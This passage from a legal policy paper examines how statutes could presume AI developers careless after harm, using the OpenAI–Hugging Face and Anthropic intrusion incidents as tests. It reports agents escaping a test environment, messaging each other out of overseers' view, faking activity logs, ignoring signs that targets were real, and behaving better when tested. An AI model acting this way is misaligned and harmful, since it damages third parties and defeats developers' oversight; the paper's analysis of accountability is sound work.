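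- It does not punish honest reporting.
- It can occur before the worst harm.

The claimant must prove the trigger, so an outsider has to be able to observe it. If the only evidence is in the developer's files, the claimant has replaced one gap in proof with another. An attorney general can issue subpoenas and so can use some triggers that the power company can't.

The more common a trigger is among careless developers relative to careful ones, the further it should move a court. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers are careless, and that a trigger occurs at 60 per cent of careless developers and 10 per cent of careful ones. The trigger then occurs at 12 careless developers and 8 careful ones, so a developer with the trigger has a 60 per cent chance of being careless. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, prior odds of 1/4 times a likelihood ratio of 6 (60/10) gives odds of 6/4. If the trigger is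 only twice as common among careless developers, the odds rise to 2/4 and the probability to 33 per cent. With this prior, the trigger has to be more than four times as common among careless developers before carelessness becomes more likely than not.

A weaker trigger can still be useful for a weaker device. A 33 per cent chance that a developer was careless might justify an order to disclose safety tests, but it is a poor reason to presume carelessness.

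Nobody can measure these ratios for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A legislator can still ask why a careful developer might meet the trigger. If there are many innocent explanations, the ratio is low.

### Training compute and dangerous capabilities

The EU's AI Act already uses training compute as a trigger. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the act presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Commission can also designate other models, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses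 no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument.

This presumption concerns what the model can do, not how its developer behaves. Every frontier developer passes the threshold, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of carelessness stays at 20 per cent. Compute is better suited to deciding which developers a law covers, although the choice of threshold is still somewhat arbitrary. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ is presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe but isn't a frontier model in either state. More efficient training could also produce a dangerous model below any fixed threshold.

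A dangerous capability found in testing may be a worse trigger, because a developer that tests less has fewer such findings to announce. OpenAI announced such a finding in August 2026, when it said that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026).

Suppose that half of all new models could attack a power grid, and that 90 per cent of careful developers test for this ability but only 30 per cent of careless ones do. Then 45 per cent of careful developers would find it, against 15 per cent of careless ones. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so the finding would reduce a 20 per cent probability of carelessness to about 8 per cent. The finding is good evidence, however, that the developer knew what its model could do. A legislature could use it to presume that an attack was foreseeable and leave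 carelessness to be shown by other evidence.

### Breaking a published safety framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The penalty for a breach is up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar rule. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*). The Act creates no private right of action, and it does not prevent a developer from arguing that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

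The power company therefore can't sue under either law. It could still offer a breach as evidence in its own negligence claim, since Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards can help show what reasonable care requires.

Finding the breach is harder. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and that the attorney general's office would not confirm whether it was investigating. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode complained that OpenAI seemed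 to be calling its own criteria ambiguous.

Developers can game this trigger mainly by making ambiguous commitments, but also by promising less. A developer that runs nineteen of twenty promised tests has breached its framework, even though it ran more tests than one that promised three and ran all three. Unless the law sets a minimum for every framework, a breach may reflect how much a developer promised more than how careful it was.

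### Missing a deadline to report an incident

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The attorneys general can seek the same penalties when a developer fails to report an incident as when it violates its framework. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

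A careful developer should rarely miss a clear reporting deadline, so a missed report could be strong evidence of carelessness. Using it as the trigger would also penalize silence rather than disclosure. But current laws make it a poor trigger.

The duty covers very few incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds that involve actual harm. These are death or injury from the theft or alteration of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the break-in at the power company injured nobody and cost $200 million, it would meet none of the harm conditions, and the developer would have no duty to report it unless the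 agent had also deceived the developer in this way.

Outsiders can't see the reports either. California exempts them from its public records law, as CalMatters notes, and New York does the same. New York's reporting office has to consider passing reports to the attorney general (Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*), so officials there could discover that a report was missing when the power company could not.

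Starting the deadline at "discovery" creates a further problem, because a developer that never reviews its logs discovers little and its deadline never starts. A better rule would also start the deadline when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have discovered the incident, although that brings back some of the argument about what reasonable care requires.

### Refusing independent testing and losing records

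California's SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them, but the governor vetoed it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, urged US senators in September 2026 to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

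A developer could refuse a review long before any harm occurs. As with withheld records, a refusal is strong evidence of carelessness only if the law reasonably protects the developer's secrets. The law should also specify a minimum scope for the review, because a developer can accept one and then narrow it until it misses the important question.

Missing records can also be a strong trigger if a statute requires developers to keep them. But AI agents can tamper with records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the independent investigators whose report Mission Local describes. A log falsified by an agent is evidence of how the model behaved, and perhaps of weak security, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted to hide something.

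### Conduct that would be a crime, and earlier incidents

The trigger in Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine is conduct that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a person did it. This is the easiest trigger for victims to use, as they may be able to prove most of it with the power company's network logs. The developer can't avoid it by rewriting a framework or testing less. New York has already adopted part of this idea in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes AI conduct that occurs without meaningful human oversight, could cause harm on the required scale, and would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

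The trigger should require real victims and real systems, because developers deliberately ask their models to break into simulated networks, and a law that counted those exercises as crimes would penalise testing. The trigger also shouldn't depend on what the model believed or intended, which a court would struggle to establish.

An earlier similar incident can be strong evidence of carelessness, particularly if the developer knew about it and left the fault in place. Because small failures may precede large ones, this evidence may also exist before a catastrophe. But the developer usually has the only evidence of its near misses, and it can avoid creating that evidence by not investigating. Publishing a near miss also gives the next claimant a trigger to use against the developer, which discourages disclosure. A legislature could reduce this effect by allowing a fixed time for repairs after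 a disclosure, and applying the trigger only if the same weakness caused harm after that time.

| Trigger | Can an outsider observe it? | More common among careless developers? | Hard to game? | Spares honest reporting? | Occurs before the worst harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Only if published | Perhaps less common | No | No | Yes |
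| Breach of safety framework | Rarely | Somewhat | No | No | Yes |
| Missed or late report | Mostly officials | Yes, if the duty is clear | Partly | Yes | Rarely, under current laws |
| Refusal of independent testing | Yes | Yes, if the terms are fair | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Missing records | After asking for them | Yes, if the law requires them | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Conduct that would be a crime | Often | Probably | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
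| Earlier similar incident | Rarely | Yes, if the developer knew | No | No | Yes |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The intrusions of 2026 are a useful trial of these triggers because the victims differed so much in what they knew.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure describes an attack by an autonomous agent and a log of more than 17,000 events. When it was published, the company had fixed the weakness and reported the attack to the police, but did not know which model was responsible. The company could then have proved conduct that would be a crime, but not against any particular developer.

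OpenAI supplied the missing name. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI was investigating suspicious activity on its own systems when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. Its agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and gone looking for the test's answers. Three days after the announcement, outsiders were still asking for basic details, and OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026).

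Evidence of earlier incidents appeared only on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. They revealed that in late May an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission and leaving each other messages in a software tool called Artifactory. According to OpenAI, a monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the same message board, but they decided that the test did not have to stop. A second alert on 5 July exposed a serious compromise. OpenAI took the tool offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents got out again the next day.

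The trigger of an earlier similar incident was therefore met before the attack on Hugging Face, but a claimant who sued in July could not have proved it. OpenAI could also point out that the July escape used a different, previously unknown flaw, and that the managers who responded on 5 July did not know how the agents had been communicating. A court would have to decide whether "similar" means the same flaw or the same kind of behaviour. The broader reading seems better for catastrophic risk, because an agent that has found one way out of a test may look for another.

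A trigger based on late reporting would probably have failed. An official from California's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar view in July, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later discovery that the agents had faked logs strengthens the argument that they used deception. Someone would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest condition to meet.

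OpenAI let two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour, but their review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded, which is most of what a court would need to know to decide whether OpenAI was careless. State officials can investigate further. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

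### Anthropic's four incidents

The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked knew far less. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found when it searched 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement. The earliest was from April. The Claude models were supposed to attack fictional targets without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

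In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Anthropic disclosed it in September, along with an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff.

Before Anthropic disclosed these incidents, no outsider could have used any of the eight triggers against it. Afterwards, the criminal conduct trigger would have fitted well. In one incident, a model took credentials and reached a database of real customer or business records. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

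These incidents also show why the trigger should not depend on what the model believed. In July, Anthropic thought its models had attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the exercise. By September it had withdrawn that explanation after finding that the models tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real. A trigger based on belief could have produced different results in July and September, although the break-ins were the same.

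| Trigger | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that would be a crime | Yes, from 21 July | Yes, from late July for three incidents and September for the fourth |
| Earlier similar incident | Yes, but outsiders could prove it only from 26 August | Only if the law counts an incident the developer had not noticed |
| Missed or late report | Probably not | Probably not |
| Refusal of independent testing | No, though OpenAI limited the review | No |
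| Missing records | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Breach of safety framework | Not established | Not established |

Both companies' models had probably passed the compute threshold, but that would not have shown whether the companies had taken care. The dangerous-capability trigger is hardly more useful here. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts inferred a "critical" hacking ability from the attack on Hugging Face itself, so outsiders made the finding after the harm had occurred.

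Meta disclosed a similar break-in that summer. If most leading developers meet the same trigger, it can't do much to distinguish the careful ones from the careless ones. A court could conclude that such failures are unavoidable, or that the whole industry was careless. American law allows the second conclusion. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. The court found a breach of duty even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Cutting off a test environment from the internet also looks cheap compared with the harm it could prevent, at least for incidents caused by a configuration error.

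### Whether triggers teach developers to disclose less

The obvious objection is that if disclosing an incident brings a presumption of carelessness, the next developer may search fewer transcripts and promise less in its framework. The public knows about most of these incidents because the developers published them. Arnold and Llerena similarly point out that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer more information face more scrutiny than those that offer less.

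Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into a company's systems and the company has not noticed. If the developer discloses the break-in, the presumption applies and it expects to pay $6 million. If it says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that the break-in is discovered anyway, so it expects to pay $1.2 million. Adding California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a missed report raises this only to $1.4 million. The penalty would have to exceed $24 million before silence cost more than disclosure.

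A legislature could instead reduce the cost of disclosure. If a prompt report spared the developer the presumption, so that the victim had to prove carelessness in the ordinary way, the developer might expect to pay $2 million. A penalty of just over $4 million would then be enough to make silence more expensive. (These figures are invented, but the penalty needed falls sharply under any similar assumptions.)

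Victims would lose something under this rule, but the organisations in the Anthropic incidents would still be better off, because without the disclosure they would have had no claim at all. The power company, which knew about the attack as soon as its transformers burnt out, would gain much less. The exemption should therefore depend on the developer telling the victim something important that it did not know, such as whose model attacked it, and should not stop a claimant from proving the same facts with other evidence. Ezell and Bucknall list wider legal privileges among their policy options, but a privilege that covered the underlying logs as well as the report would let a developer withhold evidence from claimants by reporting it.

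The other main remedy is to set minimum duties. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty begins only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law doesn't specify what the assessment must include, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. A trigger tied to a safety framework has the same problem, because a developer can avoid it by committing to nothing. Requiring a core set of tests and commitments prevents this.

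Arnold and Llerena would also widen the duty to report to cover unexpected events and security failures that have not yet hurt anyone. They would keep these reports short and allow more time for the less urgent ones. Regulators could receive some of the information anonymously and in aggregate. That would help them learn about risks but not help the power company, which needs to know the developer's name. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that even OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53. A developer that already discloses its incidents can benefit from a law that makes its competitors do the same.

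### Combining two weak triggers

Two triggers that are too weak by themselves can be strong enough together. Suppose 30 per cent of careless developers have missing test records, compared with 10 per cent of careful ones, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that 40 per cent of careless developers file late reports, compared with 20 per cent of careful ones, a ratio of 2. If the two are independent within each group, 12 per cent of careless developers will show both, compared with 2 per cent of careful ones. The combined ratio of 6 raises a 20 per cent prior probability of carelessness to 60 per cent.

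If a statute requires only one of the two triggers, it will catch 58 per cent of careless developers but also 28 per cent of careful ones, and a developer it catches will have only about a 34 per cent chance of being careless. If it requires both, a developer it catches is more likely to be careless, but it will miss 88 per cent of careless developers. A legislature could let either trigger justify a disclosure order, and require both before presuming carelessness.

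Independence is often doubtful. If a logging system fails, the developer may lose its test records and then miss a reporting deadline because it no longer has the information it needs. Suppose that, among developers with missing records, 60 per cent of careless ones and 50 per cent of careful ones also report late. The late report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The combined ratio is 3.6 and the probability that the developer was careless is about 47 per cent, so the presumption would be wrong slightly more often than right.

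Several incidents can also have a single cause. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with unintended internet access. In one incident, four runs attacked the same company. A court that counted seven runs as seven independent signs of carelessness would greatly overstate the evidence, though it could still ask why nobody had checked the internet access between January and July.

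Triggers are more likely to be independent if they come from different parts of the developer's work. For example, the power company might prove from its own logs that the agent did something a person could go to prison for, and a regulator's records might show that the developer had earlier refused a properly protected test. A broken logging system could not have caused both triggers.

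## Setting what the developer must show in reply

Suppose the power company has proved that the developer's agent broke into its network, and the law presumes from this that the developer was careless. If one engineer's testimony is enough to defeat the presumption, the developer will defeat it in almost every case. If the developer has to explain why the agent broke in, even a careful developer will usually lose. The drafter needs to require something that only a careful developer can prove.

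### How much to prove, and about what

If the aim is only to make the developer disclose its files, the law can require some evidence in reply and leave the burden of persuasion with the claimant. If the evidence may be evenly balanced, or nobody may know the answer, the developer should have to persuade the court. A statute can also demand more than the ordinary standard of proof. For some claims, such as fraud in many states, American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, which means a probability well above 50 per cent. That standard might suit a developer that deleted the old model version after learning of the break-in, but as a general rule it would make too many careful developers lose.

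The drafter must also decide which fact the developer has to prove. Reasonable care is much easier to prove than the absence of a defect in the model, because it depends on what the developer's staff did, which documents and witnesses can establish.

How hard it is to prove another cause depends on whether the developer must show that something else *could* have caused the damage or that it *did*. Under the first standard, which Germany's environmental act uses, the developer can blame human hackers in almost any case. Under the second, it needs logs or instructions that prove the other cause. A law that accepts any of these replies should make each demanding enough, because developers will choose the easiest.

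### Showing that a fault is not there

Nobody can yet inspect a frontier model's weights and certify that it will never break into a network, so a developer trying to prove the absence of a defect has to rely on tests. If an agent breaks in on a fraction *r* of tasks, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* clean tests, the developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that:

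*break-in rate < 3 / n*

After 10,000 tests without a break-in, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion tasks a month, that would mean up to 300,000 break-ins. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million tests without a break-in, which would cost $3 million at ten cents each.

A frontier developer could afford that. It would find it harder to make the tests resemble what customers will ask for, and perhaps nobody thought to test an agent that was looking for a cheaper tariff. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do.

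A drafter can avoid much of this problem by instead requiring the developer to show which dangers it looked for, how it tested for them, what it found and what it changed before release. The developer could then win even if the safeguard had a fault that reasonable testing would have missed, and it would not have to explain the model's behaviour.

Most of this evidence will come from the developer's own tests. Excluding them would leave even a careful developer with little to offer, but accepting them without conditions would let a careless one choose its best results. If a faulty safeguard has a 10 per cent chance of passing any single test, a developer that runs 20 independent tests has an 88 per cent chance of at least one pass, and could show the court only that one.

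Leading medical journals guard against selective reporting by refusing to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled. An AI law could let a developer rely on a safeguard test only if the developer disclosed every test of that safeguard, including the failures, and let an outside expert repeat the test it relied on.

### Standards, safety cases and audits

Compliance with a published standard is usually the easiest reply to prove. It shows that the developer took specified steps, which is good evidence of care if those steps address the danger that caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues point to DO-178C, an aviation software standard that requires documentation and traceability throughout a program's life. An investigator can follow a safety requirement through the design to the code and the test. An investigator can't do this with a frontier model, because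 its weights contain no line of code that implements a requirement such as "do not break into other people's networks".

A company can also comply with every rule without addressing the most important question. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge alongside formal compliance. For AI, they recommend that developers document their decisions about risk and the reasons for them, as well as their formal compliance.

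A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For the agent, the main claim might be that it will not damage other people's systems when it carries out office tasks. The developer would support this with narrower claims, each backed by evidence, such as that the safeguard blocks attempts to break in and that monitoring stops whatever gets past it. If the developer wrote the case before release, the court can see what the developer believed at the time and why. The power company can also challenge a particular step, perhaps because the developer tested the safeguard only on instructions in English.

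A long safety case can look stronger than it is. If the conclusion depends on five independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77 per cent. The people writing a safety case may also assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the team preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The team had treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

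An independent audit can check whether a developer's documents are true. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 that would require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a Californian bill on AI audits. The auditor could see everything it reasonably needed, and would have to report material deviations, its methods and any conflicts of interest. But it would mainly assess whether the developer had complied with the bill, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. A developer that promised little in its framework could therefore pass the audit without being particularly careful.

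An AI auditor that reads test reports but never runs the model could miss problems that the developer hides, as happened with the breast implants made by the French company PIP. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, audited PIP's quality system on visits it announced in advance, and PIP hid the cheap industrial silicone it was putting into the implants. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a firm had no general duty to test the devices or make unannounced visits, unless it had evidence that something might be wrong.

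Finding people to do this work is another difficulty. The Assembly committee quotes a letter in which industry opponents of an auditing bill call AI auditing "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors. Even so, a court would need some way to tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one.

How much a passed audit should help the developer depends on how often careless developers also pass. Suppose the trigger has put the probability of carelessness at 60 per cent, and 95 per cent of careful developers pass their audits. If 80 per cent of careless developers pass too, then by Bayes' rule a pass reduces the probability of carelessness only to 56 per cent, and the developer should still lose. If only 20 per cent of careless developers pass, the probability falls to 24 per cent.

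| Reply | What it can prove | How it can be hollow | What the court should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a standard | The developer took the specified steps | The standard ignores the danger that caused the harm | The rule that addressed this danger, and its date |
| Safety case | The developer had reasons to think the model safe for a stated use | The authors assumed the conclusion, or the use was different | The version from before release, with the objections staff raised |
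| Independent audit | An outsider checked the developer's claims | The auditor depended on the developer or saw only documents | The auditor's scope, access, fees and own tests |

These replies work best together. An auditor could test the weakest claims in a safety case, and a standard could specify the minimum the case must cover. None of these replies should automatically defeat the presumption.

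### Presumptions that favour developers

Several legislatures have used compliance in the opposite way, to protect a company from claims before anyone has shown that it was careless. The most generous was Michigan's, which from the mid-1990s gave drug companies a complete defence if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and its labelling. The defence failed if the company had intentionally misled the FDA about something that would have changed its decision, or had bribed an official. Patients could seldom prove that, and in 2004 a federal appeal court made it even harder by ruling that the FDA itself had to have found the fraud.

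The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024) describes the results of the state's exemption. Courts dismissed Michigan men's claims that the drug Risperdal had made them grow breasts, while patients elsewhere shared a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The state also lost a $20 million claim against Merck for allegedly misleading its health programme about the painkiller Vioxx, which increased the risk of heart attacks. Supporters of repeal argued that lawsuits give the FDA information it lacked when it approved a drug. Opponents said the FDA's process was rigorous and suggested a rebuttable presumption of safety instead.

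The repeal took effect in February 2024, but Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision* notes that it left a more general presumption in place. Under the statute, reproduced in the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 285*, a court presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if "the aspect of the product that allegedly caused the harm" met the relevant government standards. This wording is worth copying because a developer that had met a standard on biological weapons could not use the presumption in a case about hacking.

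Colorado's 2024 AI act required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, and presumed that they had done so if they complied with the act's specific duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four of these duties, all concerning disclosure. They included giving customers documentation, publishing a summary of the developer's systems and reporting known risks within 90 days. None required the system to pass a test. The presumption applied only when the attorney general enforced the act, so it would not have affected a private claim.

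The presumption ended in May 2026, when the governor signed a replacement for the act. The attorney general had already agreed to delay enforcement after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care, so there is no longer a duty to which the presumption could apply. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) states that compliance is no defence under other laws. From January 2027, it requires developers to keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years. The attorney general may also create presumptions about when software "materially influences" a decision, which could help claimants prove causation.

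The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage if a private body licensed by the attorney general had certified the AI system. Only intentional misconduct would have defeated the defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that a taxi company could notice serious faults in certified driving software, put the cars on the road anyway and owe nothing when one killed a pedestrian. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

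The bill's author then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which a claimant could overcome with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This would have given developers very little extra protection, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to offer evidence of carelessness. The presumption could have mattered if a claimant relied on the accident itself, since the amendment did not specify whether an accident counted as contrary evidence. It would also have conflicted with any presumption of carelessness, and a legislature that enacts both should specify which one prevails.

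By July 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September, together with a bill creating a register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the final version, which covers selecting and regulating, by 2028, organisations that assess AI risks. The summary mentions no protection from liability.

US Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (unrelated to New York's RAISE Act), would give AI developers immunity in return for disclosure. The immunity would cover errors by AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, use in their work for clients, but would exclude recklessness and wilful misconduct. To qualify, developers would have to publish a model card describing the product's tests and limits, and a model specification containing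 the instructions that shape its behaviour. They could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) quotes Lummis's argument that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Disclosure makes some sense as a condition of immunity there, because a doctor can read the model card before relying on the model. But the immunity also seems to cover claims by strangers. If a licensed engineer had run the agent for a client, the power company might lose its negligence claim because of documents it never had reason to read.

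The RISE Act also creates a new proof gap. A developer loses its immunity if it fails to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new fault and that failure causes harm, but usually only the developer knows when it discovered the fault.

The general case for such protection is that developers know in advance what they have to do, which is also the case Dean Ball made for licensed standards bodies. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests a looser arrangement, in which developers could earn a safe harbour by meeting industry best practices, or ignore those practices if they had a better idea and accept the ordinary risk of being sued. He also concedes that liability alone only weakly deters catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme costs out of their minds. If he is right, reducing developers' liability in return for real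 safety work could be worthwhile.

The bargain depends on the quality of the certifier's work, though. The Judiciary Committee warned that certified developers would have little reason to look for new risks. Lawyers for consumers added that a court can already consider compliance when it decides whether a company was careful. Leaving compliance for the court to weigh seems the better approach while standards for frontier AI are so new. A developer can still offer a good certificate as evidence, and a claimant can show that the certifier missed the danger.

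### Hearing evidence that is secret or dangerous

A developer's best evidence of care may describe how its model can attack power grids. Courts can hear such evidence without making it public, so the need for secrecy should rarely excuse a developer from proving its case.

A protective order limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. In software cases, judges often let only the other side's lawyers and outside experts read the source code, on a computer with no internet connection. Under such an order, the power company's own engineers, who know the grid equipment best, could not see the evidence, though the judge might admit one or two of them on the same terms.

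The judge can also close the courtroom while a witness describes the attack. American courts presume that trials are public, so the developer would need to give specific reasons for closing it. The judge should publish as much of the reasoning as is safe, or other grid operators might never learn that they have the same weakness.

Federal judges can appoint their own expert, whom both sides may question. Finding one without ties to a developer could be difficult, and a jury may accept whatever a neutral expert concludes. Anthropic's proposed terms for independent evaluators, which the Assembly committee describes, offer a starting point. Under those terms, evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and could not copy or keep confidential material, but could generally publish their concerns.

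Supervised testing may be enough for disputes about what the model does, and it would not require anyone to hand over the weights. The expert would write the tasks, the developer's staff would run them on the old model version in a sealed network, and both sides would receive the results.

A judge or neutral expert should read the evidence before accepting that it is too dangerous to use in the case. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it, although no judge had read the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment on board. The privilege in that case belongs to the government, not to private companies. A developer that keeps a test out of the case should not be able to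 rely on that test, even if it has good reasons for secrecy.

### The constitutional limit in the United States

In 1910 the Supreme Court held that a legislature may create a presumption in civil cases only if there is "some rational connection between the fact proved and the ultimate fact presumed". It upheld a Mississippi law that presumed a railway was careless when its trains hurt someone, because the presumption disappeared once the railway offered evidence.

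Georgia had a similar law with a stronger effect. In *Western and Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929), a train hit a truck at a level crossing and killed the driver. The law presumed that the railway was careless, and the jury could weigh that presumption against the railway's witnesses as if it were evidence. The Supreme Court struck the law down, reasoning that a collision at a crossing gives no indication of whether the railway, the driver, both or neither was careless.

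The court was far more tolerant in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), in which coal companies challenged the black lung presumptions. It found that Congress could rationally presume that mine work had caused the black lung disease of a miner with ten years in the mines, and it left the exact number of years to Congress. It also upheld the conclusive presumption that a miner with the complicated form of the disease was totally disabled, because Congress could have chosen to compensate that condition directly.

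The Supreme Court has never overruled *Henderson*, so a drafter should still avoid a presumption like the Georgia one it struck down. A law that presumed carelessness whenever a frontier model was somehow involved in an accident would be very similar. A law that presumed it when an agent broke into a network and damaged equipment should be much safer, because careless developers' agents probably do this more often than careful developers' agents. The legislature should record its evidence for that difference. It could instead impose strict liability and make reasonable care a defence, which gives the same result without presuming any fact.

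Criminal cases are different because the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the trial judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held this instruction unconstitutional because jurors might have thought that the defendant had to disprove intent, or that they had to find it. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy combines criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, so any presumption added to it should apply only to the civil part.

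### A clause for the break-in

A legislature could apply all this to the power company's case with a clause like the following:

1. This section applies to a civil claim if the claimant proves that an AI agent entered a computer system without the owner's permission, that the agent ran on the developer's model, and that its commands injured a person or damaged property.
2. The court must presume that the developer failed to take reasonable care to prevent the entry, and that this failure caused the injury or damage.
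3. The developer defeats the presumption only by persuading the court that one of the following is more likely than not: it took reasonable care; reasonable care would not have prevented the injury or damage; or another person deliberately directed the agent to enter the system and overcame reasonable safeguards.
4. Compliance with a standard, a safety case or an independent audit is evidence of reasonable care, but is not conclusive.
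5. The developer may rely on a test only if it discloses every test of the same safeguard and lets a court-appointed expert repeat it.
6. The developer need not explain why the model acted as it did.

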